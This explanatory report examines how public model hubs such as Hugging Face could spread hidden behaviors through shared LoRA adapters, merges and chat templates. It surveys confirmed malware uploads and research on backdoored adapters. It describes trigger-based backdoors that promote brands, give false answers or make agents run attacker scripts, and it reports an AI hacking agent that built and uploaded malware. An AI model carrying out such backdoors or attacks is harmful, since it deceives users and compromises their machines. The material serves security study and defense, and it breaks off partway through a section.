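# Public adapter-sharing hubs as channels for spreading hidden model behaviors

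## What are adapters and merges, and why do people share them?

Adapter-sharing hubs are public websites where anyone can upload an AI model, or a small file that modifies one, and anyone else can download it. Hugging Face is the main hub for language models, and Civitai is the main one for image generators. Users also combine files from several authors, compress the result and upload it under a new name. Security researchers worry that if someone plants a concealed behavior in one upload, ordinary reuse might spread it to many other models whose makers never meant to include it.

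### Base models, fine-tuning and LoRA

Nearly everything on these sites descends from a base model, a large model whose weights a developer such as Meta, Google or Alibaba has published. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Few people can afford to train a base model, but many can afford to fine-tune one, which means training it a little further on examples of one kind, such as medical questions or a fictional character's speech. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each new version is as large as the original. For GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, each version takes up about 350 gigabytes.

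Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way to avoid storing all of that again. The name stands for low-rank adaptation. They left the original weights alone and trained a small correction to sit beside them, which people now call an adapter. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, rectangular grids of numbers, and for each matrix W that the trainer chooses to adapt, the new matrix is

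W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one, and their product has the same shape as W. The rank, r, is the width of B and the height of A. The constant α scales the whole correction. B starts as all zeros, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. Training updates only A and B.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of two smaller matrices, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096). Each has 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or 0.8% of the original. The adapter's author has far fewer numbers to train and store, but the adapter can still change every weight in the original matrix because the product BA is also 4,096 by 4,096. The low rank limits the variety of patterns in which those weights can change.

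An adapter's share of a whole model's weights is usually smaller still, because trainers adapt only some of the matrices. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that a rank-16 adapter on the attention matrices of Google's Gemma-2-9B has 17.9 million weights, or 0.193% of the total. When Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, at rank 4, the file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. At that size, the base model and a hundred adapters take up 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies of the model would take up 35 terabytes.

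In the original LoRA experiments, full fine-tuning of all 355 million weights of the model RoBERTa-large gave an average score of 88.9 on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, while training only 0.8 million weights with LoRA gave 89.0. Despite their small size, adapters can therefore change a model's behavior about as thoroughly as full fine-tuning does, at least on tasks of that sort, and this applies to unwanted behavior as well.

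Making an adapter has also become easy. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey of LoRA, includes example code that turns the method on with two extra commands.

### Loading, swapping, merging and quantizing

An adapter does nothing without its base model. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the manual for the company's widely used software, an adapter's folder must contain a weights file and a short configuration file that names the base model. When a user loads the adapter with one line of code, the software reads that name, fetches the base model and attaches the adapter to it. A model can hold several adapters at once, and the user can switch each on or off.

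Hot-swapping overwrites one adapter's weights with another's while the model stays in memory. According to Hugging Face's *Hotswapping adapters*, it works properly only for LoRA, and the new adapter must modify the same layers as the old one or a subset of them. Within those limits, a user can try many strangers' adapters in a row without reloading the model.

An adapter's owner can fold it into the base model by computing W′ once and saving the result, then discard the adapter. One reason people do this is that the folded model runs exactly as fast as the base model. Anyone who still has the adapter can subtract BA to recover the original weights, but someone with only the folded model sees a complete set of weights with no sign of which part came from the adapter.

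Merging in the fuller sense combines the weights of two or more models or adapters, usually with no further training. The simplest method is a weighted average. For adapters on the same base, the usual recipe adds up their corrections, each multiplied by a coefficient, and adds the sum to W. Three variants come up again and again in the research:

- Task Arithmetic scales every correction by a common factor, often one half.
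- TIES discards the smallest changes, settles by weight of numbers whether each remaining weight should go up or down, and averages only the changes that agree.
- DARE drops a random part of each correction and enlarges the rest to compensate.

The choice affects ordinary quality. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, combined four public adapters for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the result on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The base model alone solved 70.7%. Adding the four corrections at full strength lowered this to 60.3%, while Task Arithmetic at half strength gave 70.5%.

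Hobbyists merge models because it takes few resources. Crisostomi (2026) notes in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging* that merging needs no training data, runs on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics card, and can be as simple as choosing a few coefficients. Merging appeals to hobbyists because it can combine skills. For example, merging a model that writes code with one that speaks Japanese can produce a model that codes in Japanese. Crisostomi estimates that roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, are merges.

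Quantizing a model means rounding its weights so they take up less space. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights fills about 16 gigabytes. At 4 bits, it fills about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Users can load an adapter on top of a quantized base model, or merge the adapter into the base model first and quantize the result. In the second case, the rounding makes it impossible to subtract the adapter exactly. Third parties do much of this work. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, describes a new layer of intermediaries that quantize, fine-tune and repackage models made by others. So several parties may have altered or repackaged a model between its developer's release and the file a person runs.

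### What a hub page shows

Each model or adapter on Hugging Face has its own page, and most of the page is a model card that the uploader writes. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the card should describe what the model is for, how it was trained and how it scored on tests. Labels at the top give the license, the training datasets and the base model. The site uses the base-model label to work out whether the upload is an adapter, a fine-tune, a merge or a quantized version, and to link it to its parent model. Uploaders can also set the relation by hand, and a merge should list all its parents. The recorded lineage therefore depends on what uploaders choose to enter and what their software fills in.

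Shared adapters can contain accidental mistakes. Aharon and colleagues found one listed on its page as suitable for Llama 3.1, although its configuration file named the older Llama 3 as the base. When they added it to their four-adapter merge, the score on the math problems fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. The same adapter had looked no stranger than the sound ones on ten short test prompts. Another adapter, supposedly a coding specialist, changed the weights so little that the model behaved as if nothing were attached.

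They then drew a random sample of 80 adapters from search results for two popular base models and checked whether each adapter's stated base exactly matched the model they had specified, and whether the adapter changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. Six met both conditions. The rest are not necessarily broken, since many of the mismatched ones presumably work well on the version they were made for. But a person who picks from search results without reading the configuration file will often get something other than what they wanted, and may not notice.

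### Hidden behaviors and where they sit

A hidden behavior is any behavior a model has acquired from its maker that users aren't told about and wouldn't see in ordinary use. One form is the backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a recipe assistant might give sound advice except when someone mentions a particular brand of stock cube, when it falsely warns that the product is contaminated. The brand name is the trigger, and the false warning is the backdoor behavior. A trigger can be an everyday word like this one, which innocent users will set off, or an odd string of characters that only the attacker would think to type.

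A disposition is a general tendency that shows across many inputs and needs no trigger. For example, a homework helper might praise every essay slightly more than it deserves. Each answer looks normal on its own, so the tendency becomes visible only when someone compares many of the helper's answers with those of another model.

Such behaviors can sit in three different parts of an upload.

A behavior stored in the **weights** is spread over millions of numbers, none of which means anything by itself, so nobody can read the file and tell what it will do. Of the three locations, merging acts directly only on the weights, because it is arithmetic on them.

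A language model reads a conversation as one continuous text, so it ships with a small program, called a chat template, that combines the messages and marks who wrote each one. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* points out that this program runs every time the model produces an answer. A tampered template can add an instruction that the user neither typed nor sees, without changing the model's weights. Many people who run models locally download them in GGUF, a format that puts the weights, settings and template in one file. *Trust at Inference Time*, a study of these templates by the security company Splunk, puts the number of public GGUF files in the hundreds of thousands.

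Pickle, a Python format for saving data, is the default for weights in PyTorch, the field's main programming framework. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that opening a pickle file can execute arbitrary code. Such an attack is ordinary malware and mainly threatens the computer, though the code could also alter the model as it loads. Safetensors, a safer format, stores only the numbers, and Hugging Face's own tools now save adapters that way. However, *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), an announcement from the security firm Trail of Bits, still describes pickle's use in major frameworks as pervasive.

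Templates and loading code spread when somebody copies the file that contains them. A behavior in the weights can spread that way too, but it can also spread through a merge, which adds those weights to others to make a new model. The new model then has no file that anyone could match against the original.

### The size of the hubs and the appeal of strangers' adapters

When Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site had more than 18 million users and 3 million models, and that over 200,000 companies used it. Hugging Face (2026) had reported 13 million users and a little over 2 million models for 2025. Derivative models account for much of the growth. According to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes, there were 151,448 models built on Alibaba's Qwen family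 alone, and 180 to 210 more appeared every day in the first seven months of 2026.

How many of these are adapters is harder to say. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, a paper chiefly about merging backdoored adapters with useful ones, counted the adapters listed under four popular base models on 8 May 2025:

| Base model | Adapters | Of these, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-hf | 1,909 | 1,836 (96.2%) |
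| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 936 | 896 (95.7%) |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 850 | 783 (92.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 848 | 796 (93.9%) |

These four models are among those with the most adapters, so they are a poor guide to the typical model. But LoRA's share is above 92% in every row, so research on LoRA covers most of what people exchange. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) mentions hundreds of thousands of LoRAs across the whole site.

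Civitai is the most active platform for sharing open text-to-image models, according to *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinić, 2026), whose dataset from the site covers over 230,000 models. Adapters there typically let an image generator reproduce one art style, object or person. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a popular one can be downloaded hundreds of thousands or even millions of times.

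Most people probably wouldn't run a whole model from an unknown author. *LoRATK* (Liu et al.) notes that a stranger's language model has to compete with tested ones from Meta or Alibaba and seldom offers a clear advantage. People have more reason to try a stranger's adapter, because it is quick to download and easy to discard, and the base model underneath still comes from a familiar company. Often there is also no official alternative. No large laboratory publishes an adapter for one particular fictional character, for example, so users must choose between a stranger's adapter and none. This argument is based on how these communities work, not on a survey of users, but Civitai's download figures are consistent with it.

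Public adapters offer users a real but modest benefit. Liu, Je and their co-authors tested 958 public LoRAs for Llama 3.1 8B on 62 tasks, after tuning the strength of each on 100 examples. The best improved on the base model by more than 5% on several tasks. Few did meaningfully better than a new LoRA trained on the same examples, so a user with suitable data and some skill gains little from using a public one. Plenty of users have neither, and many of them, especially in role-play communities, run everything on their own machines, where no company monitors the output or can step in if an adapter misbehaves.

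## What malicious uploads have been found on public hubs?

Security companies have been finding malicious models on Hugging Face since at least 2024. Most of these uploads use the model only to deliver ordinary malware, such as a program that steals passwords. In November 2026 a researcher also found uploads that changed what a working model wrote.

Automated scanners flag far more uploads than anyone has confirmed as attacks. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a security company that checks models in partnership with Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models by May 2026. It found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them (1.3%). An issue can be a risky file format that an honest uploader chose out of habit, so not every issue is an attack. The confirmed attacks differ mainly in which part of the upload did the harm.

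### Code that runs on loading

Most of the known attacks run a program on the victim's computer when the model loads. Some attackers hide the program in a pickle file. Others include Python files in the upload, as honest uploaders also do when Hugging Face's software doesn't yet support their model's design. The software runs these files only if the user has turned on a setting called trust_remote_code. Turning it on means trusting the uploader as much as the maker of any other program the user installs.

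*Some Models Pose Security Risk*, from DeepLearning.AI, summarizes an early survey that the software security company JFrog published in 2024. JFrog flagged around 100 worrying models, 95% of them built with PyTorch. About a fifth opened a reverse shell, which lets an outsider run commands on the victim's machine. JFrog warned that other security researchers may have uploaded some of the models, so the count may overstate the number of real attacks.

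In 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, found malicious models that Hugging Face's pickle scanner had missed, and called the technique nullifAI. The scanner relied on a list of dangerous functions and could not properly check damaged files. The models also opened a reverse shell, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. Rapid7 describes pickle-based model files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, programs that give an outsider continuing control of a computer.

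Several attackers have posed as publishers of small Qwen2 models. One such upload, in March 2026, contained a reverse shell and no real weights. halaali198 reports in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* that it had 108 downloads in three days, and that Hugging Face's scanners either showed "No issue" or had not yet run. The upload is no longer on the site.

Pluto Security uncovered a much larger campaign that autumn, described on the Russian site SecurityLab in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). Beginning in September, seven accounts published 31 malicious repositories in two waves, targeting people who run models on servers with graphics cards. The most popular repository contained no model and had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Its script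 installed a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's hardware to earn cryptocurrency, and deleted any rival miners it found. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

Pluto found the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the linked accounts after Pluto complained, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face then blocked the most popular upload, though a copy under another account was still available when Antipov wrote. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. Pluto cautions that download counts don't measure how many servers were infected, since a script can download the same file many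 times.

Attackers have also begun using AI agents for this work. On 24 November 2026, a new account published a program for stealing passwords and access keys, disguised as a version of Meta's Llama 3.2. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI hacking agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the program. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's machine and posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. JFrog used that leak to identify the agent.

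Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second fake model. It had no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Only two were lures, while nine were technical tests and two were there to receive stolen data. JFrog found no sign of a real victim, and nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

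### Impersonation and name takeover

Uploaders use false names to get people to download harmful files, whichever part of the file does the damage. The fake Qwen2 and Llama uploads copied only a model's name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a closer imitation, which the company's researchers found on 7 May 2026. The uploader copied the model card of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word and added a loading script that fetched a password stealer on Windows machines.

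The page reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). Researchers suspect that somebody inflated both figures to make the page look trustworthy. Hugging Face removed it, and further analysis revealed six more repositories with a similar loading script. If the researchers are right about the inflation, this download count is the least informative of the cases here, despite being the highest, and people who choose models by popularity were relying on a number the attacker could inflate.

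An attacker might also take over a deleted account's name. When a Hugging Face user deletes an account, another person may be able to register the same name and recreate a model at its old address. Any software that still fetches the model from that address then receives the new owner's file. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this attack in 2025, called it model namespace reuse, and showed that models in Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogs were exposed to it. Hive Security lists such takeovers among five ways to attack AI model repositories.

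Name takeover is a particular concern for adapters because an adapter's configuration file identifies its base model by name. Someone who took over that name could supply altered base model weights to users of every adapter that lists it, without changing the adapters. Users would be safe if they already had a copy of the base model or had set their software to download a specific version.

### Chat templates

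A chat template is plain text, so an attacker can change a model's behavior by editing a few lines, without any training. The Israeli company Pillar Security publicly described the method in July 2025. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pillar and Fujitsu, then measured how well it works.

Researchers added fewer than ten lines to the chat template of each of 18 models from seven families. If the user's latest message contained a chosen phrase, the altered template inserted a hidden instruction above everything else in the conversation. Otherwise, it produced the same text as the original. In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. The researchers asked each model 500 questions under four conditions, using the original or altered template with or without the phrase.

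The models answered 90% of questions correctly on average with the original template and no phrase. Adding only the phrase, or only the altered template, made almost no difference. When both were present, accuracy fell to 15%. Many of the wrong answers were believable. For example, one model said that Nikola Tesla's father had planned a career in medicine for him, when the correct answer was the priesthood.

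The results for two of the families show what happens as models get larger:

| Model | Correct normally | Correct when triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.6% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |

The larger models in these families followed the hidden instruction more faithfully. Fogel and colleagues link this to the larger models' greater general ability to follow instructions, but they have not shown that this is the cause. One exception is Qwen3-4B, a newer small model that still answered 67.6% of the triggered questions correctly.

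The same method worked on agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. In one demonstration, an agent used a web browser to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four triggered trials, it sent the buyer's name, address and test card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials where the agent never reached the checkout, it sent nothing. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for attacks on agents, two models carried out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of triggered runs, while a third, Qwen3-8B, did so in only 19%. Qwen3-8B often worked on the user's task instead, or ran out of space for its reasoning before acting.

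The team also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face. The site's security scan of one of them raised no flags, and the team then took the models down. They had already reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it wasn't a vulnerability in its system. The makers of LM Studio, a popular program for running models at home, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

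By then the method was effective and public, but there was no sign that anyone was using it. Splunk looked for malicious templates among the 156,838 GGUF models that Hugging Face listed in January 2026. Its analysts removed duplicates, leaving about 50 templates that seemed worth reading, and found nothing malicious in them. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on the site in April, so Splunk may have grouped some different templates together. Even so, a widely used attack would probably have shown up.

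The first reported attacks came ten months later. Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and reported the scan in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, on the security site Malspark. The scan analyzed 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). It also looked for extra bytes after the weights in GGUF files. A GGUF file records where its weights end, and programs such as LM Studio ignore anything after that point, so an attacker can append an entire program without affecting how the model runs.

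Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models, all still online, with 2,428 downloads in total by the next day. The "victims" in the report's title are downloads, as the report explains, and nobody knows how many computers the attackers reached. The models came from two accounts running separate campaigns.

An account called Mir2k published two malicious models, which were downloaded 1,488 and 458 times. Both had a Windows trojan appended after the weights, though their templates were clean at first. The account had created 14 repositories on 22 November. The other twelve were empty and were named after models that other developers were expected to release soon, presumably so that the account could fill them when the real ones came out.

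On 26 November, the day of the scan, Mir2k replaced both templates with ones that instructed the model to begin every reply with a line of code. If the user pasted that line into PowerShell, the Windows command tool, it would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. The trojan could steal browser passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes and webcam video, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. Loading the model was harmless by itself. People who had downloaded the model before 26 November had the trojan on their disk, but not the template with that instruction.

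The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, which had 482 downloads in total. When the user's message contained a very common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction telling any agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it out of sight. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. These three models had a real backdoor of the kind that Fogel and colleagues had tested. The attack could work only if the model obeyed the instruction and the user had given it permission to run commands.

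All five models were advertised as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed the base model's tendency to refuse certain requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 such models on the site in July 2026. Here too, users can seldom choose an official version instead.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). That day, an identical copy of one of the malicious files was still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it showed 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed the match from the file's digital fingerprint.

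The scan covered templates and surplus bytes but did not examine the weights or test how the models behaved, so it would have missed a backdoor in the weights of any of the 3.27 million repositories. Düzgün also released a tool that rebuilds a clean GGUF file, but it copies the weights unchanged, including any backdoor in them.

### Weights

Unlike the attacks described so far, a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT put the harmful behavior in the model's weights. It is the best-known upload to do so. Mithril Security, a French startup, edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, with a method that changes one stored fact while leaving most others alone. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person to walk on the moon. It answered much as before on other subjects, and its score on a standard benchmark barely changed. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under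 a misspelled version of EleutherAI's name, and the site later disabled it.

PoisonGPT contained no malicious code and no altered template, so a scanner that looks for either would have missed it. Its makers wanted to show that a tampered model could be spread through a public hub. They announced what they had done and chose a false claim that most readers would recognize as false.

Weights can also carry ordinary malware. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 laboratory study in which researchers hid a program in the least important digits of a model's weights. The weights only store the program, which does nothing until other software extracts and runs it, and the model's answers hardly change. A merge would scramble those digits and almost certainly destroy the program, whereas a learned behavior might survive.

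An intruder inside a hub could alter hosted models without uploading anything. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026, but the company saw no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

The attacks also differ from the feared scenario in how they spread. The individual uploads described here were complete models or fakes of them, not adapters. Where more copies appeared, the attackers seem to have made most of them. For example, the copy on Ollama was under the name timdedid, and the second wave of fake Qwen2 models came from the same operation as the first. No innocent user is reported in the accounts of these campaigns to have merged a malicious upload into something new and passed it on.

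### Do attackers avoid the weights, or does nobody look there?

One explanation for this record is that ordinary malware makes money sooner. A cryptominer starts earning within minutes, and a thief can use or sell stolen passwords the same day. The attacker doesn't need to know machine learning or, as the fake Qwen2 campaign showed, even have a model. *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a clearer example, which JFrog reported on 1 December 2026. Attackers had set up 3,501 pages in Spaces, the part of Hugging Face meant for AI demos, to advertise fake video game cheats. At least one page led to a password stealer. The attackers needed no AI for this and used the hub as free web hosting with a reputable name.

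A backdoor in the weights is a slower way to make money. Adapters are cheap to make, but the attacker has to offer one that people want to use, then wait for someone to use it where its output has consequences and with an input that contains the trigger. The attacker also needs a way to profit from what the model writes. If the victim is chatting with it privately on a laptop, the attacker may never find out that the backdoor worked.

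Agents remove some of these difficulties, because a hidden behavior in a model that can run commands can install malware directly, which is what timdedid was attempting. But a template can do the same. Fogel and colleagues' templates worked on models from seven families without any training, so a thief has little reason to tamper with weights while few people check templates. If hubs started checking every template, that could change, because it would then be easier to hide something in the weights.

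The other explanation is that malicious weights are already on the hubs and nobody has the tools to detect them. Researchers caught the known attacks because those attacks left readable evidence, such as a loading script, forgotten backup files or a leaked key. Malware also leaves traces on the victim's machine, where antivirus software or an alert administrator may find them. A backdoor in the weights might only produce an occasional bad answer, which most users would mistake for an ordinary model error. Hugging Face's scanners look for known malware, unsafe pickle code and similar flaws in files, but they don't examine the weights. The surveys by Splunk and Düzgün didn't either.

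How much comfort to take from the lack of finds depends on how likely these checks were to find anything. Let p be someone's initial estimate of the chance that at least one popular upload has a backdoor in its weights, and let d be the chance that existing checks would have exposed it. If the checks turn up nothing, the estimate should fall to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the probability that public hubs host adapters with hidden malicious behaviors is 50% before any checks. If the checks had an 80% chance of detecting such adapters, finding none would lower the estimate to about 17%. If they had a 5% chance, it would only fall to about 49%. These numbers are illustrative, but the chance of detection for checks that never examine the weights must be much closer to 5% than to 80%.

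Chat templates provide better evidence, because someone did look for attacks there. Pillar published the method in July 2025. It was easy to use and nearly invisible, and it passed Hugging Face's scans. Six months later, Splunk's survey, which could have detected the method, found no one using it. This suggests that attackers had little interest in changing what models say. When they did start using it, in November 2026, it was to install a trojan and to run a script on the victim's machine. Since attackers were this slow to use templates, they have probably been even slower to tamper with weights, which is harder and brings no greater reward.

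A thief can profit from a cryptominer, but it would be useless to someone who wanted a model to recommend a certain product, repeat a political falsehood or write code with a particular flaw. That person would want a behavior that nobody notices for years, and would have reason to hide it in the weights rather than in a template, which anyone can open and read. The record of malware found on public hubs therefore gives almost no information about how many such people are uploading models. Finding out would require testing the weights or behavior of a large sample of public uploads, including adapters.

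## Can one adapter hide a backdoor and still do its advertised job?

Researchers have built adapters that hide a backdoor and still do their advertised job in coding, math, medical advice and image generation, though mostly on small models. Doing the job well helps a backdoor spread, because people download an adapter for what it does well. If a coding adapter writes poor code, users delete it, and nobody recommends it or merges it into something else, even if its backdoor is reliable. *The Philosopher's Stone* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, 2025) therefore says a malicious adapter needs a backdoor that works, normal behavior when the trigger is absent, and popularity with downloaders.

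Liu, Je and their co-authors found that few public adapters do much better than a newly trained one, so a malicious adapter only has to perform modestly well to compete. It also doesn't have to pass any institutional review, as the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Many users judge an adapter only by whether it seems good at its job.

### How one adapter learns two responses

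An attacker usually takes ordinary training examples for the task and mixes in some poisoned ones, which pair the trigger with the response the attacker wants. Training adjusts the adapter's weights to reduce the average error over the whole mixture:

average error = (1 − p) × (error on ordinary examples) + p × (error on poisoned examples)

Even when only 2% of the training examples are poisoned, the ordinary examples usually don't cancel their effect, because the ordinary examples don't contain the trigger. They teach the model how to respond when the trigger is absent and have much less effect on how it responds when the trigger is present. The adapter can therefore reduce the error on both ordinary and poisoned examples by responding differently when the trigger is present.

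Even a small adapter can hold both a backdoor and its advertised behavior. For an input x, it adds (α/r) · B(Ax) to the output of each matrix it modifies. Ax is a list of r numbers, each measuring how strongly the input matches one pattern, and B turns each number into a change in the output. If one of these numbers is close to zero for ordinary inputs and large for triggered ones, the change it produces will appear only with the trigger. Real adapters probably spread both behaviors over many such numbers, but a rank-8 adapter on two matrices in each of a model's 32 layers has 512 of them. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, a study of defenses, Fu and Gao (2026) put the capacity needed at less than 1% of a model's weights.

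An adapter's hidden behavior and its advertised job interfere with each other when the model can hardly tell a triggered input from an ordinary one. A tiny change in the input then has to produce a completely different output, and training on each kind of example tends to undo what the model learned from the other. Language models can easily tell a question about one company from a question about another, so a topic makes a convenient trigger.

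### A planted brand name

In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on Llama-2-7B with two adapters, one trained to write code on about 20,000 examples and the other to solve math problems on about 800. They then made backdoored versions with poisoned examples equal to 1% to 2% of the task data, which would be only 8 to 16 examples for the math adapter. GPT-3.5 wrote the poisoned examples, so the attacker needed little more than the task data and the means to train an adapter.

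One backdoor made the model mention a different company's brand when asked about a certain technology company. The clean adapters never did this, but the brand appeared in 85% of relevant answers from the backdoored coding adapter and 92.5% from the backdoored math adapter. Another backdoor made the model answer questions about a certain politician negatively. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is most positive, the coding adapter's average score fell from 73 to 30, and the math adapter's from 76 to 32.

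The adapters' scores on their advertised tasks hardly changed:

| Model | Coding test | Math test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B alone | 17.4% | 27.7% |
| With clean adapter | 19.8% | 30.2% |
| With brand backdoor | 19.4% | 29.9% |
| With opinion backdoor | 22.0% | 29.3% |

The backdoors did no obvious damage to the adapters' performance, but the clean adapters had improved on the base model by less than three points, so there was little improvement to lose. The math test is multiple choice with five options, so guessing would score about 20%. An adapter with a stronger skill might lose more of it. The test of the backdoor was probably small, because all the brand rates in the paper are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a set of 40 questions.

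Liu and colleagues also tested which weights the backdoor relied on. Their adapters modified attention matrices, which combine information from different words, and feed-forward matrices, which process each word separately. When they removed the feed-forward part of the math adapter, the brand rate fell from 92.5% to 35%, while the math score stayed at about 30%. Removing any one type of attention matrix left the brand rate between 75% and 95%. The backdoor and the math skill therefore seem to have relied on partly different weights, which would explain why adding one barely hurt the other. This result comes from one adapter on one model, though, and other backdoors may rely on different weights. Liu and colleagues did not test larger models, other model families or agents.

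### Larger models and tools

Dong and colleagues tested adapters for the 7-, 13- and 33-billion-weight versions of Meta's original LLaMA and for ChatGLM2-6B, a Chinese-English model. They found that plain poisoning often worked badly on LLaMA unless about 30% of the examples were poisoned. They suspect that a small adapter has difficulty memorizing the link between trigger and response.

The paper presents two stronger attacks. An attacker who has suitable training data can use a more capable model to rewrite the poisoned examples so that they read naturally, and this rewriting cost less than $20 per dataset. An attacker without such data can train a heavily poisoned adapter on unrelated text and add its weights to those of a popular clean adapter. On the 13-billion-weight model, with 5% of the examples poisoned, this fusion attack raised the share of triggered answers containing a fake phishing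 link from about 50% to nearly 100%.

More natural poisoned examples were not always more effective. Plain poisoning of 100 out of 10,000 examples made a medical adapter for ChatGLM2 recommend a fictitious drug in more than 92.5% of triggered answers. With rewritten examples, the rate was below 20%. Almost all the rewritten recommendations had different wording, and Dong and colleagues think a fixed phrase is easier for the model to memorize.

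The backdoored adapters otherwise worked well. The attacker's keywords appeared in less than 1% of answers to ordinary questions, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most four points. Thirty volunteers compared clean and backdoored models' answers to ten ordinary questions. On average, they rated the backdoored models' answers slightly higher, and they could hardly tell which model was backdoored. Ten questions is a short trial, but many people probably test a new adapter less carefully.

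The team also gave a backdoored 33-billion-weight model control of a computer's command line. When a user asked it to install a certain popular program, the model was supposed to download and run a script from the attacker's address, for which the researchers substituted a harmless one. Across 100 rewordings of the request, the best adapter produced the attacker's command 99% of the time, and in a form that would run 86% of the time. It never produced the command in response to 100 unrelated requests.

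A similar attack, in which the model sent phishing emails, was less reliable. Plain poisoning worked up to 63% of the time, while the fusion attack failed, perhaps because the email tool came with longer instructions. Both agents carried out only single commands. Dong and colleagues did not test agents that plan and complete long tasks, or adapters for models with more than 33 billion weights.

### Tampering with adapters that already have users

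An attacker may prefer to copy a popular adapter, but will seldom have its training data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked 311 adapters in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* and found that only 35 had fully public training data. *LoRATK* avoids the need for this data by merging a ready-made backdoor adapter with a useful one. Chen and colleagues instead tailored the backdoor to each adapter.

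They had a strong model write sample inputs for the task and used the published adapter's own answers as the correct outputs. They trained a heavily poisoned adapter on these examples, then blended it with the original. To preserve performance on the task, they measured which parts of the original adapter most affected its answers and changed those parts least. An attacker needs the published files, one high-end gaming graphics card and paid access to a model such as GPT-4.

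Chen and colleagues tried this on six adapters from public sources. The false trigger rate in the table is the share of inputs without the full trigger that set off the backdoor anyway.
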